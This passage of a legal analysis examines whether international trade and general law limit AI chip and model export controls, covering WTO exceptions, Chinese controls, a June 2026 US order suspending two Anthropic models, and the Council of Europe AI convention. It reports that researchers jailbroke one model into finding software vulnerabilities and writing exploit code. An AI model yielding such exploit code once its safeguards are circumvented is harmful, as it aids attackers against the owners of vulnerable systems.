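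Article XI covers products, which plainly include chips but may not include model weights sent over the internet, since WTO members have never agreed whether an electronic transmission counts as a good or a service. The treaty on services mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to sell in a member's market, and has no general ban on export restrictions. If State A refused State C both chips and weights, State C would have a much stronger trade claim over the chips.

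### Equal treatment

Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment. If a member gives any advantage to goods bound for one country, including easier export formalities, it must immediately and unconditionally give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. Letting an American company ship a chip freely to Japan but not to China appears to breach this rule. The Diffusion Rule would have been an even clearer example, because it divided countries into three groups according to how freely each could buy the same chips.

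Governments have avoided testing the argument. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was granting export licences for Western Europe but refusing them for Eastern Europe. The other parties to the GATT declined to examine Article I. Cuba's delegate said there was no need, since the security exception overrode it, and the parties rejected the complaint by seventeen votes to one. South Korea made a similar claim in 2019 against Japanese controls on chemicals for chipmaking but withdrew it in 2023, before any ruling.

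Jaffe suspects that this silence reflects a shared belief that Article I does not fit export controls. Fear of the security exception explains the silence equally well, because a government gains little by proving a breach that the other side can then excuse. Article I itself contains no exemption for security. China also would not have to identify a lost sale, because under WTO rules a breach is presumed to harm the other members.

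### The security exception, clause by clause

If the controls breach Article I or Article XI, the United States needs Article XXI, the security exception. Its clauses cover different situations.

Clause (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could use this clause in a panel hearing to withhold intelligence about how the Chinese military obtains chips, but it might then have trouble proving its case.

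Clause (b) allows any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls under one of three headings. The first, nuclear materials, does not cover chips.

The second heading covers traffic in arms and in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". Jaffe thinks this heading gives the United States its best argument. No panel has interpreted it, but he draws on a test proposed by the trade lawyer Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the item is to reach a military user, how militarily sensitive it is, and whether there is military tension. In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies had acquired Nvidia chips despite the controls, so a panel could accept that some of this trade indirectly supplies China's military.

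China can answer that most of the buyers are companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which want chips for commercial services. Czechoslovakia made the general objection in 1949, warning that practically anything can add to a country's war potential. China can also cite the American statute on export controls, whose aims include leadership in science and technology. The H200 policy also helps China, because if buyer checks are good enough for Washington to allow some sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, a panel might ask why Washington previously presumed denial for all such sales. The United States could reply that its assessment changed as better chips became available, and that the H200 is no longer the most powerful.

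The third heading covers action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A claim under this heading would be hard to sustain, because the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2022, a month after the first chip rule, and have met three times in 2026.

Clause (c) protects actions a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. It would excuse a refusal to sell chips to a country under a Security Council embargo. No such embargo applies to China, which could veto one.

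### Who decides what security requires

No panel ruled on the exception for seventy years, until *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), in which Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the exception was wholly "self-judging", so the panel had no power to continue with the case once a government invoked it. The panel disagreed and held that a panel must determine for itself whether a war or emergency exists. A member may generally decide what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, but it must act in good faith, and its measures must be at least a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia won under this test because its armed conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

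A panel applied the plausibility test against Saudi Arabia in 2020. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's serious dispute with Qatar was an emergency, but it could not see how refusing to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari sports channels protected Saudi security.

In 2020, after Beijing tightened its control of Hong Kong, the United States required importers to label goods from the city as made in China. It defended the rule as a response to an emergency in international relations. The panel in *United States – Origin Marking* (December 2022) rejected that defence, holding that an emergency must be of the utmost gravity, a breakdown or near-breakdown in international relations, and that American concerns about Hong Kong had not reached that level. Panels rejected the same defence that month in four cases about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. China brought one of those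 cases and filed its chip complaint three days after the panels' reports in the steel and aluminium cases came out.

The United States maintains that all these panels should have stopped as soon as a government invoked the exception. In March 2026 it proposed that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation to that effect. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* explains that each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed, and a panel could only record that the member had invoked the exception. The United States argued that litigation over security is futile because no government would withdraw a measure it thought essential.

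The words "it considers" support the American view. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice contrasted them with another trade treaty that used only the word "necessary", and it decided for itself what was necessary under that treaty. But the words do not clearly extend to the three headings. If a member could also decide for itself whether there was an emergency, the drafters would have had no reason to list circumstances, and any government could escape any trade obligation by calling its measure a matter of security. The panels' reading gives effect to both "it considers" and the list.

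A December 2024 proposal from the Biden administration would have let the injured country bring a "non-violation" claim, a complaint that a lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it reasonably expected. The other government could keep the measure but might have to compensate. The 2026 proposal leaves out this remedy, and a post on the IELP Blog raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports it. The WTO's General Council made no decisions on reform at its October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, so the panels' reading has not been replaced.

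On that reading, Jaffe expects the United States to show an essential security interest and a plausible link to the chip controls without much difficulty. The case would then depend on whether the controls fit the military supply heading. He calls the viability of China's claims a "close call" and rates the American defence between close and likely to succeed. His estimate is reasonable for a heading that no panel has applied, but it concerns the controls on the most advanced chips, and a rule that also blocked ordinary commercial chips would be harder to defend.

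### A ruling that nobody could enforce

China might gain nothing even from a clear victory. WTO members adopt a panel report almost automatically unless one side appeals, in which case the report isn't binding until the appeal is over. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case and has not had enough since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. It did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A government that loses can therefore halt the case by appealing.

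In January 2023 the United States appealed the Hong Kong labelling and steel reports to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals. If it lost over chips and appealed again, the members could not adopt the report or authorise China to suspend trade benefits in retaliation. China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration instead of appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

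Other governments would still give some weight to a panel's reasoning, and a finding against the United States could help a country such as Malaysia negotiate its own access to chips. But China may have little interest in pursuing the complaint, because a panel could uphold the American defence, and a narrow reading of the security exception would also limit China's own export controls.

### Chips made outside the United States

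Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from American territory would not cover them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, under which certain goods made abroad need an American licence if their makers used American technology, software or equipment. Völkerrechtsblog notes that nearly every advanced chip depends on such inputs at some stage. Even the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, uses American components. If a foreign company breaks the rule, BIS can put it on the Entity List and cut it off from American suppliers.

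The United States can rely on the *Lotus* judgment here because its officials enforce the rule only at home. They threaten penalties that take effect in the United States rather than seizing chips in Taiwan, and a company that wants American software accepts conditions on its use. The United States can also argue that states have long claimed jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens their security.

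Other governments have objected to the idea that a country keeps jurisdiction over its products once they are abroad. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that no rule of international law allowed a state to control people abroad because of where their goods or technology came from. The United States lifted the measures that November, so no court decided the dispute.

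The objection is stronger against the November 2026 rule, which can require a data centre outside the United States to get a new authorisation for chips it already owns if it starts serving a Chinese customer. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). BIS once advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS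 now maintains that a rule of October 2023 already banned the practice. An American court might reject the rule because Congress did not authorise it, but that would be a decision about American law rather than international law.

Whether international law permits these controls remains unsettled. Under the presumption of freedom, China would have to show a rule that forbids this use of jurisdiction, and its evidence consists mainly of protests. American allies have often gone along with the controls, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own on chip equipment, which makes it harder to argue that states generally regard the American system as unlawful. If State A's chips were made with American tools, Washington could prevent its training run by refusing a licence, whereas State B would need to find a rule of international law that State A had broken.

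### China's own export controls

China has restricted its own exports in much the same way. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it said it would in principle not permit exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. It also imposed stricter checks on graphite. In April 2025 it required licences for seven rare earths. In October it copied an American method it had condemned, extending its controls to some goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1 per cent of the value.

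Most of the newer measures are on hold because of a trade truce. China first suspended its ban on gallium and the other materials in November 2025, and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The October 2025 measures are suspended until 10 January, the day the truce expires. General licensing requirements and a ban on exports to American military users still apply, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China will also add forty products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export.

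A ban on selling gallium to one country raises the same problems under Articles I and XI as a ban on selling chips to one country. China would have to rely on Article XXI, and its argument that these materials can supply a foreign army closely resembles the American one. It would have difficulty defending the ban as retaliation. General international law allows a state to respond to another's breach with an otherwise unlawful act, known as a countermeasure, but WTO members have agreed to seek redress for trade breaches through WTO procedures, and China has not obtained a finding against the United States.

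The conduct of the United States and China also matters for customary international law, because neither government acts as though international law requires it to sell strategic goods. Each calls the other's controls an abuse but claims a right to withhold such goods for its own security. They disagree about how far that right goes.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Forty-two states, not including China, coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. It dates from 1996 and replaced a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. The participants agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, and exchange information about sales.

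The Arrangement is a political commitment between governments and is not meant to be legally binding. Its founding document lets each participating state alone decide whether to allow or refuse a transfer, and participants apply the lists through their own legislation. A participant that sold a listed chip without a licence would face complaints from its partners but would not breach a treaty. The Arrangement also gives no country a right to buy an item just because it is not on the lists.

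The participants, including Russia, change the lists by consensus. According to Kumar, Russia has in effect blocked new controls on advanced semiconductors since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies responded by adopting similar controls nationally. They needed no one's permission because the Arrangement leaves participants free to go beyond the lists.

Putting an item on a common control list does not settle a trade dispute either. The WTO's guide indicates that even a restriction required by a binding treaty, such as the convention on trade in endangered species, must be justified under WTO law. A political commitment can hardly carry more legal weight than a treaty, though a panel might accept a common list as evidence that an item is militarily sensitive.

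### Whether general law contains a duty to trade

A state that is refused exports has to rely on general international law if it has no trade treaty with the seller's state. Nicaragua tried this in its 1986 case against the United States, which had stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90 per cent and imposed a full trade embargo in May 1985. Nicaragua accepted that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they violated the principle of non-intervention, the customary rule against coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself.

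The Court described this claim in paragraph 244 of its judgment and rejected it in paragraph 245, saying it was unable to regard the economic measures as a breach of the customary principle. It later added that a state does not have to continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to.

The United States had a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua. The Court held that the embargo breached this treaty and was not necessary to protect American security. The treaty therefore made unlawful an embargo that customary international law allowed. Likewise, the legality of the chip controls depends on the WTO agreements, and a country outside the WTO would have no rights under them.

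The 1986 judgment covered only the measures before the court, so more extreme pressure might still amount to intervention. In a 1970 declaration, the General Assembly said that no state may use economic measures to force another to give up the exercise of its sovereign rights. Refusing to sell chips to State C for fear of how it would use them does not fit that description. Neither does an offer like the one in the Diffusion Rule, which promised more chips to countries that adopted American security standards, since a government could decline and keep its basic quota. Threatening to cut off all chips, including those for hospitals and banks, unless State C changed its government would come much closer. Using chip access to bring other states into an AI treaty would fall somewhere between these cases, and the 1986 judgment suggests that a court would be slow to condemn it.

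Kumar also relies on the right to development, which the General Assembly proclaimed in 1986 in a declaration that does not bind states as a treaty would. The United States cast the only vote against the declaration. Even if the right has since become customary law, it does not specify which goods one country must sell to another, so State C could not use it to claim a particular shipment of chips.

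## The June 2026 United States order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also withhold a finished model. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Customers abroad lost access to both models overnight. State C would risk the same loss if it rented State A's model over the internet instead of obtaining the weights.

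### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

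At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. He required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. American export rules broadly define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered a French engineer at Anthropic's offices in California as well as a bank in Paris.

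Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On the same day Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to customers whose names it had shared with the government, a limit that officials had requested without issuing an export order. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable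 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops over 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed the government, but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also committed to give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious misuse quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. These commitments build partly on cooperation that began before the order. They are voluntary in form, although Anthropic had a strong reason to offer them because it had just lost its two newest models.

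### The disputed reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the specific danger. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

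David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response for the order.

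Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, describing the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later reported that eight other models, including some of its own older ones and two from OpenAI, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models, since none can prevent every jailbreak. The comparison with other models is relevant evidence, but Anthropic has the most to gain from it.

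*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can ask what the model adds to the tools an adversary already has, in which case Anthropic's comparison is a good defence. Or it can control any model with a dangerous capability, whether or not other models have it too. The argument for the second approach is that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. This is a strong reason for caution about exporting weights, but a weaker one for caution about remote access, which Anthropic ended within hours.

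Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company. If accurate, the report would at least connect the order to China, one of the countries covered by the regulation Lutnick cited.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for those measures "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Her ruling did not address the export order, and a poor case for the earlier measures does not prove that the government invented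 the concern behind the later one.

### The authority Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, section 744.22(b) of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

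Such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually name specific counterparties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require licences for every foreigner in every country.

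The government's best defence is that Anthropic could not tell who its users were, so any foreign account might have belonged to an intelligence officer. This defence would justify stricter identity checks more easily than a restriction based on nationality, because an officer could also have opened an account while posing as an American, and the letter did not restrict American accounts.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section also sets out a process for identifying those technologies. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that this process requires. They also asked whether other models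 had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restriction.

BIS had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests it could publish a control with technical thresholds that every developer could read, using category 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. That would still leave open which transactions count as exports.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the export rules' exemption for widely disseminated software as another possible defence for Anthropic. This defence is difficult to combine with Anthropic's strongest argument, that users never received any software, because the company would also have to claim that it disseminated software to them.

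### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the United States might regard as the export: the weights, the answers and the use of the running model. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract, she receives the answer as text, while the weights stay on the server.

The weights are the easiest to control, since they are the technology itself. A company can export them without sending them abroad, because American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the weights were controlled, giving them to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would count as exporting them to Canada. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could keep some of the researchers needed to fix a flaw away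 from the model. The rule would not affect the lawyer in Toronto, who never receives the weights.

Some of the models' answers might be exports. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 gave the lawyer working attack code, Anthropic would clearly have released that code to her, and it could be controlled, though a summary of her contract would not be. Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the models as a whole, without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help build.

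The order therefore depended on treating access itself as an export. For users inside the United States, an export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. A person typing prompts sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS had also advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

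In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes restate an existing power to remove doubt, but together with BIS's own opinions it makes the broad reading of "export" hard to defend.

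The government's best technical argument is that access to a model gradually transfers its technology through distillation. In distillation, a user sends a model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. The second model acquires some of the first one's abilities, although its developer never obtains the weights. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

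The essay in the Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which people generally cannot read. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every use of a model a release.

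The comparison is limited because the exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, and sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export. But a remote user receives no object code, and one summary of a contract reveals almost nothing about how Fable 5 works. A customer who sends millions of prompts to build a rival model can extract much more, so distillation is a reason to control bulk extraction but a poor one for excluding every foreign user.

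### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside. It argued mainly that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

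Legion also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on economic emergencies protects from certain controls. That argument was less promising, because Lutnick had relied on the export rules and the export control statute has no such protection.

Legion dropped the case after foreign users regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), and no judge decided whether the order was lawful. Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results that way. Negotiation worked for Anthropic, but it left BIS free to use the same legal theory in another letter.

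### Whether other states had a right to continued access

General international law imposes no duty to trade, so a government whose citizens lost Fable 5 needed to rely on a treaty to challenge the order. The most relevant WTO agreement is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), because a customer who buys answers from a model without receiving a copy of it is most naturally buying a service. The GATS covers services that a company in one member's territory supplies to customers in another's. In 2004 a WTO panel held that a commitment to open a market to such services includes delivery over the internet, unless the member says otherwise.

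That commitment does not help the lawyer in Toronto. Under the GATS, a member promises to open its market to other members' services and suppliers and to treat them no worse than its own. Here the United States restricted Anthropic, an American supplier. The GATS also has no general ban on export restrictions, so if State A stopped State C's hospitals from using the model, their being customers would not give State C a claim.

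A claim based on equal treatment would also have been weak. The GATS requires each member to treat services and suppliers from all other members equally well, but Lutnick's order covered every foreign country. If he had exempted Britain but not France, France could have made a better argument on behalf of a French law firm advising clients in New York, because the firm would have been a foreign supplier competing in the American market against British firms with a better tool. Where the United States had promised to treat foreign and American suppliers equally in a sector, a foreign firm could also complain that its American rivals had the model and it did not. In June 2026 American firms had lost Fable 5 too, but the later approval of Mythos 5 for selected American organisations came closer to this kind of discrimination.

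If a state had established a breach, the United States could have invoked Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, a security exception similar to the one for goods. The exception covers services supplied "directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". The United States could have cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, but most of the people it excluded were ordinary customers. The exception also covers emergencies in international relations, but a flaw in one company's safeguards would be unlikely to qualify as recent WTO panels have interpreted the term.

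The United States could also rely on Article XIV, which allows measures necessary to maintain public order against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A panel would ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Anthropic's new classifier suggests that one was, but the company needed about two weeks to build it and get the government's agreement. A short suspension would therefore be easier to justify than a permanent one.

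Canada and Mexico had the best treaty argument. Article 19.11 of their trade agreement with the United States bars a party from prohibiting or restricting electronic transfers of information across borders when a covered business needs them for its work. Legion's employees in Canada would make such a transfer whenever they sent a document to Fable 5 and received an answer. The United States could reply that it had restricted access to a product and left companies free to send information elsewhere. It could also invoke Article 32.2, which allows measures that a party considers necessary to protect its essential security interests and, unlike the WTO exceptions, does not list the circumstances in which they apply. A tribunal might still require good faith, but Canada would have struggled to win.

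Human rights law offers even less. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but the United States signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it. The right also does not entitle anyone to a particular commercial model.

The duty to prevent transboundary harm also does not require a state to supply other countries with useful technology. A foreign bank that lost access to Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding its own vulnerabilities, but if a hacker later attacked the bank, the damage would not come from an American activity. If Fable 5 could help attackers, the duty might support restricting it, but an order to protect other countries would have to cover American users too, since they can also attack computers abroad.

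State C could obtain a right to continued access through a treaty requiring State A to keep the service running, or at least to give notice before ending it. A contract with the company would provide less protection, because the company has to obey State A's export laws and a private contract does not bind State A under international law.

### Jurisdiction over foreign users

The order affected people worldwide but was mainly addressed to an American company. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its own companies, even when doing so harms foreigners. Foreign users, such as a lawyer in Toronto, lost a service but took on no new duty towards the United States. Jurisdiction was therefore easier to justify than under the American rule that requires licences for certain chips made abroad.

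The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, who are under US territorial authority. The deemed-export rule links an engineer to another country only to decide whether American law requires a licence, and it gives that country no right to the technology.

The terms "reexport" and "transfer (in-country)" in Lutnick's letter are more controversial because they cover movements of an item after it has left the United States. If Washington required a licence for a British company to give its lawfully held copy of the weights to another British company in London, Britain could object that American law does not apply to technology everywhere it goes. European governments made this objection in the 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. It matters much more for exported weights than for remote access, because a customer with only remote access has no copy to pass on.

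### The political response abroad

The reactions described in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence research institute RUSI, were political. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the Group of Seven summit in France shortly after the order, but did not discuss it with them. RUSI thought the shutdown encouraged countries that want their own frontier models. The European Commission had just proposed measures to build up European technology and computing capacity, and a group of companies in Britain had announced a "fully sovereign" model. RUSI also expected more countries to rely on models with published weights, many of which are Chinese.

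Foreign governments had little reason to sue over an 18-day outage. The WTO's consultation period alone can last 60 days, the treaty claims were weak, and the company expected to settle the dispute quickly. RUSI's account mentions no formal claims, but this is poor evidence that governments accepted the order as lawful.

American law constrained the order more than international law did. The Commerce Department had to identify a statutory power, explain how access could be an export, and follow any required procedure. Legion could challenge the order in court, and members of Congress could demand reasons for it. Foreign governments had no comparable way to test the order and would have struggled to name an obligation it breached. But the restriction ended through negotiation, before a judge ruled or Congress changed the law.

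### Later rules on exporting models

The United States has not replaced the June order with a general licence requirement for models. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), that control required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations anywhere in the world. State A's model would have exceeded the threshold tenfold. Published weights were exempt, which gave developers worried about licences a reason to publish.

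The rule that removed this control may still restrict some access to models through the chips that run them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites BIS's explanation of its new licence requirement for chips going to large data centres. The requirement can apply when a chip exporter has reason to know that a customer of the data centre is providing advanced models to a Chinese company, even if the customer is not Chinese. BIS can also send new "is informed" letters under the rule, and is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. According to WilmerHale, the Remote Access Security Act had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

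On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed a more direct control in draft additions to its list of restricted technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export a model's weights and core private technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), or ranks in the global top ten on some public measure. By 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the training threshold, while four had passed the parameter threshold. The licensing rules were still a draft, but companies had to register covered exports immediately.

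The Chinese draft avoids much of the American problem because it focuses on weights, source code and other technology that a recipient could keep. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of the technology, license it abroad, or place it under foreign control. None of these cases clearly covers a foreigner who only sends prompts, although the ministry can add others. Technology that is already public is exempt. Whether publishing new weights counts as an export is a harder question in China, where most leading developers release their models that way. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open publication.

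## The Council of Europe convention and the US–China statements of 2026

The limits considered so far come from older rules about ships, smelters, weapons and trade, or from one country's export controls. Governments have also begun to negotiate about AI itself. The results so far are a human rights treaty, not yet in force, and a series of promises the American and Chinese governments announced after their leaders met in 2026. State A has joined no AI treaty, but these texts show how far other states have been willing to limit themselves, and State B would cite them if it argued that a general rule was forming.

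### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The negotiations had begun in 2022 and included the United States, Canada and Japan. The Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

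The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with the human rights duties they already have. They must take measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, and try to stop people from using AI to undermine courts or democratic institutions. If an AI system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must have a way to complain and enough information to contest decisions made using the system. Governments can choose how to meet most of these duties, and several apply only "as appropriate".

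Article 16 is the most relevant to frontier models. It requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with stronger measures for more severe or more probable harm. Where appropriate, this includes testing a system before its first use. Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it can fulfil this duty without imposing either.

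The Council of Europe convention has weak enforcement. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and they must set up independent oversight at home. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so the convention does not give the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

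### Security, research and private companies

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. National defence is outside the convention altogether. The European Commission (2025) explains that this follows from the Council of Europe's Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

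The convention also does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must still, as appropriate, exchange useful information about significant effects of AI, including risks that have arisen in research.

The convention gives parties more discretion over private companies than over public authorities. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take other appropriate measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe.

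Governments have already chosen different ways to cover private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it would use its AI Act to apply the principles to companies that market, make available or use AI systems in the Union. The EU declaration does not mention European companies that supply a model only to customers outside the Union.

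### Whether any article would stop State A

If the convention were in force and State A had joined it, the research exclusion would cover most of the training run, because nobody can use the model until the run has finished. The exception for testing might apply if the company let an unfinished model act on the open internet, where it could get into people's medical records. State A would then have to manage the risks of that test, but it could let the training continue. The convention sets no limit on the number of operations in a training run.

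No article of the convention deals with exports or model weights. Once the company makes the model available, the research exclusion ends and State A must address the risks of the company's conduct. State B could argue that these include the risk that State C's police will use the model to track dissidents. This is a reasonable reading of a treaty about human rights, but the text does not specify whether a party must protect people in other countries. If the weights were for State C's army, State A could rely on the defence exclusion.

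The convention would not help State C obtain the weights either. It encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with its terms and to include them in exchanges of information, but it gives nobody a right to the technology.

### One ratification

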